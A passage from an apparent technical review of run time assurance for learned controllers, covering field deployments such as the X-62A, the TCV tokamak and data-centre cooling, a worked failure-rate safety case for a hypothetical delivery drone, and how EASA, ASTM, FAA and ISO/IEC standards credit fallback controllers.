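*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found through interviews that F-16 pilots generally liked the system and trusted it to an appropriate degree in its first year. They tended to blame its faults on hardware and said that its activations had not harmed its reputation. This suggests that nuisance activations were rare enough to tolerate, but their rate per flight hour cannot be calculated from interviews.

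Air forces have continued to buy such systems. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. About a year later, Asia Times reported that 92% of US Air Force and Air National Guard F-35As had the software and that it had not yet saved any of them. Aviation Week reported that the US Navy also plans to fit it to the Super Hornet and the Growler. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes control of an F-16 that is about to crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

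### Learned policies in the X-62A

The X-62A is a highly modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades. In December 2022 it became a test bed for machine-learning pilots in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. There were 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, reports that four companies flew their algorithms over "a 17-hr. period", which fits those dates only if the 17 hours are total flying time.

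Shield AI, one of the companies that developed the aircraft's software, says in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate". The flights are therefore evidence about systems with learned parts, not necessarily about a single network flying the whole aircraft.

Two separate protections reduced the risk of a crash while these agents were flying. The first was a set of automatic "safety trips", which monitor more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft in a safe condition. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that engineers had proven this system in the late 1990s (through use and testing, not mathematically) and left its core unchanged when they upgraded the computers for machine learning in 2022. The second was a safety pilot, who could disengage the agent independently.

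This independence made the flights possible. Edwards Air Force Base explains that testers had historically ruled out machine learning because of its high risk and the lack of independent control. It also reports that the safety pilots did not have to use their switch.

That is a good result, but it covers only one of the two protections. An automatic trip could end a manoeuvre before the pilot saw any need to act, so engineers would also need a count of trips to know how often the agents approached a limit. DARPA later reported only 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the aircraft flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of them, the true rate of interventions could still be as high as 13% per flight at the 95% confidence level. DARPA also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across those flights, so the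 flights were not all tests of the same controller.

In an account carried by Space War, the programme's manager said the team had met no major issues in the flights but had seen some differences from simulation, as it expected. A fallback has to tolerate such differences, and a disturbance bound based only on the simulator would not include them.

Testing has since moved to other tasks. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes trials of missile-evasion software. More than three years after the first flights, the fallback still included test pilots ready to disengage the software.

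### A fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, which is a hot, electrically charged gas. The plasma in many tokamaks is unstable, so a controller must keep correcting the fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies to make these corrections on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland.

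The policies learned entirely in simulation, then ran on the machine without further training. They set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second. In one demonstration, the typical error was 0.6% of the target for the plasma current and about 0.8 cm for the position of the plasma's edge. Training penalised conditions in which the simulator was known to be inaccurate, so the policy learned to stay in those where its training was most likely to carry over to the machine.

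A conventional controller started each discharge and handed over to the policy at a preset time, whereas a Simplex switch depends on a safety check. A human operator could not have served as the fallback either, because the policy would have sent over a thousand commands before the operator could react. The experiment was acceptable largely because a TCV discharge lasts at most a few seconds, and losing the plasma in a research device of this size normally ends the discharge without serious damage. The result is strong evidence that the policy transfers from simulation, but weak evidence that it would be safe in a power plant, where losing the plasma could damage the vessel.

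### A chemical plant and cooling systems

In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the materials company JSR let a reinforcement learning controller run a distillation process at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 consecutive days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand, because standard automatic control could not manage the process. The engineers trained the controller on a plant simulator and checked its outputs before letting it set the valves directly.

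If nothing went wrong in those 840 hours, the failure rate was at most one per 280 hours with 95% confidence, assuming the hours are independent. That limit is far above the failure rates that safety systems need, but the plant's operators and existing control system remained in place. The plant's owner adopted the controller permanently in 2023, after about a year of operation. The companies reported that it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. They published its running time and savings, which measure performance, but the number of times an operator corrected it would be a better measure of safety.

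Google gave software direct control of cooling in several of its data centres in 2018. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. Collect readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Use neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use.
3. Discard actions that break the operators' safety limits or about which the networks are too uncertain.
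4. Send the best remaining action to the data centre.
5. Check it against the local control system's own limits, and carry it out if it passes.

Operators can leave this mode at any time, which returns control to the rules that ran the cooling before. The fallback is therefore a conventional controller that has been in service for years, which is enough to support a soft constraint but not a proof. Average energy savings rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months.

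Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, later tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The main difficulties included satisfying constraints, learning from previously recorded data, and measuring the savings fairly.

Human supervision is much more credible for a building's cooling system than for an aircraft, because a building takes minutes to overheat and an operator has time to notice a bad command and restore the old control rules. For a machine that can leave its safe set within a second, engineers should count a human override as a fallback only if they have measured how quickly people respond and included that delay in the threshold for intervening.

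### A satellite and a walking robot

On 30 October 2025, a learned controller used reaction wheels to turn the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation in orbit. These are motor-driven wheels whose changes in speed rotate the satellite the other way. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that the controller was trained entirely in simulation and repeated such manoeuvres successfully. They compared it with InnoCube's conventional attitude controller and examined where the real satellite behaved differently from the simulated one.

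The first test took place within a single nine-minute pass over the ground station. Pointing a small research satellite the wrong way for a few minutes does little harm, and a conventional controller was available. The results support the learned controller's accuracy, but they cover too few manoeuvres to show that its failure rate is low.

Walking robots are the clearest case of learned control without a proven fallback. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and ran it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robot completed a 2.2 km mountain hike with 120 m of ascent in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner suggested for a person.

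The policy combines a terrain map from the robot's sensors with what it infers from the robot's joints. When snow or tall grass makes the map wrong, the policy relies on the joints. This works like a fallback for perception, but it is part of the same trained network, so no proof covers the switch from one source to the other. Engineers accept this because a fall usually damages only the robot, but that reason doesn't hold for a heavy robot working next to people, who could be injured if it fell.

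### How the record compares with the research

The table sets out what each policy learned from, what could override it and what its operators published.

| System | Training | Override | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | None; the pilot flies | The system itself is the fallback, with a pilot override | Saves and test recoveries |
| X-62A | Mainly simulation | Automatic safety trips and a safety pilot | Flights, and no use of the pilot's switch |
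| TCV tokamak | Simulation | Conventional controller before a timed handover | Tracking errors |
| Chemical plant | Simulator | Operators and the existing control system | Days of operation and steam saved |
| Google cooling | Operating data | Local limits, earlier rules and operators | Energy saved |
| InnoCube | Simulation | Conventional attitude controller | Pointing accuracy |
| ANYmal | Simulation | Human operator | Distance and time |

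None of the published safety arguments for these cases relies on a formally verified fallback. Hobbs and colleagues say run time assurance is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems, with examples that include road vehicles, robot arms and spacecraft. The cases above support this claim for the general arrangement of a monitor and a second controller, but much less for the invariant sets and barrier functions that make up most of the research.

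In the research literature, by contrast, fallbacks often come with proofs, but the surveys found that most experiments are simulated. Simulation makes it easy to count violations. Yun and colleagues checked 10,000 simulated flights for violations, whereas the first X-62A campaign had 12 flights, and its published record of interventions is a single statement about the pilots.

Simulation also explains why so many policies now reach real machines. Schoellig and colleagues credit high-quality synthetic data and large-scale parallel computing with extending reinforcement learning to harder control problems. Policies trained in simulation have worked on the tokamak, the satellite and the walking robot. None of these experiments relied on a fallback's disturbance bound, so they do not test whether such a bound also holds on hardware.

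Hardware experiments that combine a learned policy with a fallback, such as Wendl and colleagues' race car and Nesti and colleagues' rover, are smaller. Neither group had a complete proof for the physical machine.

Future records would be far more useful if operators published the hours of operation and the number of automatic and human takeovers for each version of the policy. Operators should also record how many takeovers proved unnecessary, how much safety margin remained when each one began, and every case in which the fallback acted too late. From 50 takeovers in 1,000 hours, for example, engineers could estimate that the system relies on its fallback about once every 20 hours. If the smallest remaining margin was close to zero, they would also know to recheck the disturbance bound before the next flight.

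## Arguing that the whole system is safe

A takeover rate, a proof about the fallback and a record of clean test flights each provide evidence about only one part of a system. To show that the whole machine is safe enough, engineers combine them in a safety case, a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. An assessor, such as a regulator or an independent engineer, then looks for flawed steps in the argument, which takes judgement as well as calculation. Zheng and colleagues still list combining evidence from different components as an open research problem, and they warn that a strong test result for one learned component does not show that the complete system behaves correctly.

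### The parts of a safety case

In a hypothetical example, a learned policy flies a delivery drone between buildings. The hazard is a collision with a building. The engineers claim that this will happen at most once per 100,000 flight hours, as long as the drone flies on mapped routes in winds of up to 10 m/s. The fallback brings the drone to a hover. A monitor decides when the fallback must act, and a switch connects the fallback to the motors.

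| Part | What the engineers state | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | From every state in the recoverable region, it stops the drone before a building | Reachability proof and conformance tests of the model | A recorded flight outside the predicted set |
| Monitor | It triggers the fallback before the drone leaves that region | Proof that the margin covers position errors of up to 1 m | A larger position error |
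| Switch | The fallback's first command reaches the motors within 50 ms | Verified code and timing measurements | A later command |
| Policy | It needs rescue at most once in 100 hours | Flight logs for the same version and routes | A higher rate |
| Assumptions | The map shows every building, and the wind stays below 10 m/s | Site survey and weather limits | A new crane on the route |

The last column matters because an assessor cannot test a statement such as "the policy is robust". If no observation could disprove the claim in a row, the engineers should rewrite it.

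The assessor should also check that each assumption in one row has evidence elsewhere. For example, the monitor's proof allows for position errors of up to 1 m, so the engineers need test data showing that the errors stay within that limit. If they collected the data in open fields, the case has a gap, because satellite positioning is less accurate between tall buildings.

### Calculating the failure rate

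Suppose the policy needs rescue once in 100 hours, and the rescue fails in 1 of 10,000 cases. If r is the rate at which the policy needs rescue and q is the probability that a rescue fails, the drone hits a building at the rate

r × q = 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is ten times better than the engineers claimed.

Even if the proof and the software are correct, q is not zero, because one of the proof's assumptions may be false during a rescue. The engineers might estimate that in 100,000 rescues, the wind exceeds its limit in four, the position error is too large in three, the motors are weaker than the model assumes in two, and the command arrives late in one. The probability that at least one of these happens is then at most 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000, even if the causes are related.

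The estimate of q must reflect the conditions in which real rescues happen. Suppose the fallback fails in 1% of rescues in strong gusts and in none of the others. If 1% of the test rescues take place in strong gusts, the tests give a q of 0.01%. But gusts may also cause many of the policy's errors. If half of all real rescues happen in strong gusts, q is 0.5%, and the drone hits a building 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, five times the claimed limit.

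### Faults that affect the policy and the monitor together

The calculation also fails if a single fault can both create a danger and stop the fallback from taking over. Suppose a satellite receiver reports a position several metres to one side of the true one. The policy steers towards a building that appears further away than it is, and the monitor does not trigger the fallback because it uses the same receiver.

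If s is the share of dangerous situations that come from such a fault, the rate becomes

r × [s + (1 − s) × q]

With s = 1%, the rate at which the drone hits a building is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), or about 10⁻⁴ per hour. This is a hundred times the rate from the first calculation and ten times the rate the engineers claimed.

Improving the fallback would hardly reduce the collision rate, because almost all the collisions come from cases in which the fallback never acts. Even if it failed in only 1 of 100,000 rescues, the total rate would drop by less than 1%. Adding a second position sensor of a different type would help more. If comparing the two sensors reveals 95% of the shared faults in time for a rescue, s falls to 0.05% and the rate to about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the claim.

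The engineers cannot estimate s from takeover logs, because a blinded monitor records no takeover. A fleet with this fault would log slightly fewer takeovers than one without it. The engineers have to look for shared faults directly, by feeding false readings into the sensors during tests or by checking the drone's position estimate against an independent reference system on the ground.

Supporting the value of q also takes many tests. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 rescues without a failure. At one rescue per 100 hours, a fleet would need about three million flight hours to collect them. The engineers will therefore have to stage or simulate most of the rescues, and they should explain in the safety case why these resemble real ones.

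The calculation should also include unnecessary takeovers, since a sudden stop can itself cause an accident. If the monitor triggered the fallback unnecessarily once an hour, and one in 100,000 of those stops let a gust push the drone into a wall, these accidents alone would reach the permitted rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Design errors in the monitor's software are harder to account for. A programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so engineers cannot treat it like a worn part that fails at random. Safety standards deal with this through assurance levels. The more harm a component's failure could cause, the higher its level, and the more strictly engineers have to specify, review and test it.

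### What ASTM accepts for drones

If a fallback protects the machine, engineers would like to give the learned policy a low assurance level, or none. The most direct support for this is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which the standards organisation ASTM developed mainly for drones.

ASTM describes run time assurance as an alternative to the usual assurance process for a "complex function", a term that covers learned policies. Engineers can leave the policy itself unassured, but they must assure the simpler components (the monitor, the switch and the fallback) to a level set by how much harm the policy's failure could cause.

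Several mandatory requirements match the rows of the drone's safety case. Engineers must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, handle failures of the monitor and the fallback, and use the system only where they have shown it can protect the machine. ASTM calls these operating conditions the coverage and defines them as the points where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can keep the machine safe.

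Engineers should calculate this coverage separately for each hazard. Otherwise, a point could count as covered when its only monitor detects low battery charge and its only fallback avoids buildings, even though this combination protects against neither hazard.

ASTM also addresses shared sensor faults. All data must pass through an "input manager" before reaching the monitor or the fallback. The manager uses a model of how the machine moves to check whether independently measured quantities are consistent. In the drone example, it could reject a satellite position that jumps by 5 m while the accelerometers register no movement. It would be less likely to detect a position that drifts slowly, so engineers still need to estimate how many faults it misses.

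In its practice, ASTM advises that designers should not use run time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function, here the policy, and should specify an acceptable rate of false alarms. In ASTM's terminology, "should" marks a recommendation. This is a weakness, because a manufacturer could comply without limiting how often the fallback has to take over from the policy.

ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in 2026, but that does not mean regulators accept it. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of whom works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explained the revision in a paper. This shows that the regulator took part, but not that it approves a particular design.

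### The European and American regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a fallback less credit. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA accepts that engineers may be unable to explain a network fully or to supply all the evidence it wants about the training. They can then reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the network's output and switching to a traditional backup system. EASA may require the monitor and backup to be independent of the network.

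Credit for a backup cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in protection against cyber attacks. Engineers also may not lower the assurance level of software or hardware in the part of the system that contains the network, although in conventional aircraft design they can sometimes lower a component's level when an independent component protects against the same failure. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in components with either of the two highest levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It plans to revisit these limits once it has gained experience with the technology.

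Under Issue 02, a fallback can change the evidence engineers must provide about the policy, but it does not lower the policy's assurance level. Issue 02 is guidance to prepare for future rules, and it does not cover reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) has since released a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft were due by 12 August 2026.

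According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the draft, EASA proposes a one-level reduction for systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A manufacturer would have to show a benefit over present operations, so having a fallback would not be enough. The post also describes an independent "operational oversight system", similar to a runtime monitor, that would take over the role of a human supervisor. However, a blog post is weak evidence for what the final guidance will allow.

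Binding European rules are still in preparation. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025) describes this as the first of two steps, with a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

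In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that month, EASA (2026) wrote that the effort spent on assurance should match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. It gave an example that resembles the case for a fallback: a software tool may need no qualification if someone checks all its output fully and independently. But the example concerns tools that aviation organisations use in their work, and EASA did not extend it to controllers that fly an aircraft.

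The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance starts with the evidence needed for specific uses and leaves broader standards for later, so a manufacturer has to agree with the FAA, project by project, on how much credit to give a fallback controller. The roadmap also distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that continue to learn in operation.

### ISO and IEC standards for other machines

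IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, is more favourable to a learned policy backed by a fallback controller. It separates a machine's ordinary control system from the safety functions that protect people if control fails. Engineers need not treat the ordinary control system as a safety function if it is independent of those functions and they claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour for it. They must support the claimed rate with data.

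The drone's policy would easily meet the condition on the rate, because it needs rescue 10⁻² times per hour, a thousand times the minimum rate. (Aviation has its own rules, but a learned controller for a factory robot could use this route.) The condition on independence is harder to meet, because a policy and a monitor that rely on the same sensor are not independent. IEC 61508 also treats a safety function that must act more than once a year as "high demand", and engineers must then limit its dangerous failures per hour instead of per rescue.

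For cars, ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. The monitor and fallback can be assigned the highest safety integrity level, while the policy they supervise needs only ordinary quality management. However, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a policy may brake too late without any malfunction because it learned the wrong behaviour. Engineers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such hazards.

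ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 document on functional safety and AI, comes closest to covering learned policies with fallbacks. It discusses designs in which a supervising function keeps an AI component's behaviour within safe limits. It also has a category for AI that is outside a safety function but can affect it indirectly, which fits a policy that determines how often the fallback must act. But it is a technical report, and ISO technical reports contain no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

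### Whether the fallback can stand in for evidence about the policy

Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. Under conventional aviation software standards, engineers must trace what a program does to written requirements. They can do this for a monitor and a simple fallback, but not for the individual weights of a network. ASTM adds the commercial argument that manufacturers can improve the policy after approval with few changes to the certified parts. Without run time assurance, manufacturers might have to wait years for accepted methods of certifying the network itself.

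The main objection is that a policy that often needs rescue is a hazard, because the fallback could fail at each rescue. If an update to the drone's policy raises the need for rescue from once in 100 hours to once an hour, the fallback's proof remains valid, but the drone hits buildings 100 times as often. Frequent stops may also create dangers that the original safety case did not consider, such as a second drone hitting the first from behind.

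Both views are compatible with an approval that limits the rescue rate. With the second position sensor, about 0.06% of dangerous situations end in a collision, so the drone meets its limit of 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour if the policy needs rescue no more than once in 60 hours. The manufacturer could update the policy without repeating the fallback's proof, but would have to show that each new version stays within this rate. That takes at least 180 test hours, and more if any takeovers occur. It would also have to check each version for new shared faults, for example if the policy relies more heavily on the satellite receiver.

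This is a much smaller task than proving the policy safe. To show directly that the policy hits a building at most once in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours without a collision for each version of the policy. A fallback can greatly reduce the evidence needed for the policy, as long as the monitor, switch and fallback meet their own requirements and shared faults are rare.

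### Questions for judging a published safety claim

Readers can apply the same reasoning to research papers, which seldom come with a full safety case. EASA's conference paper suggests questions for regulators to ask manufacturers, including what the system should not be used for and how its operators would notice declining performance. The table adds questions about the fallback and applies them to the quadrotor test in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 paper by Yun, Li and Azizan that combines a learned recovery manoeuvre with a small certified set.

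| Question | Answer for the quadrotor |
|---|---|
| What is the hazard, and what do the researchers claim? | The quadrotor could hit a 3 m ceiling. They claim that it never does. |
| Which parts does the proof cover? | The filter and the certified set. The policy and the learned manoeuvre need no proof. |
| What does the proof assume about the machine? | An exactly known model without disturbances |
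| From which states does it hold? | Those from which the manoeuvre reaches the certified set safely in time, which were 84% of the relevant states |
| How often does the policy need the filter? | On every test flight. With the filter removed, none were safe. |
| Which fault could mislead both the policy and the filter? | An error in the estimated state, which both would use on a real quadrotor |
| Does the check finish in time? | A decision took 0.62 ms. A real aircraft would need a limit for the slowest decision on its own computer. |
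| What do the tests add? | 10,000 simulated flights without a violation, which limits the failure rate in similar simulations to 0.03% per flight |
| Which changes would require new evidence? | A heavier load would change the model and require a new proof. A retrained policy would require new performance tests. |

The words "provably safe" are therefore accurate for the model, but not yet for a real quadrotor.

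How often the policy needs the filter has the largest effect on a future safety case. A target path that rises above the ceiling is a demanding test of the filter but a poor way to operate a real machine. If the filter has to prevent a collision on every flight, r is at least one per flight, and the policy contributes nothing to safety. To limit collisions to one in 100,000 flights, the engineers would then have to show that the proof's assumptions hold on all but one of them. If they planned paths that stay below the ceiling and the policy needed the filter on only one flight in 1,000, the assumptions could fail on one in 100 of those flights and the quadrotor would still meet the same limit.
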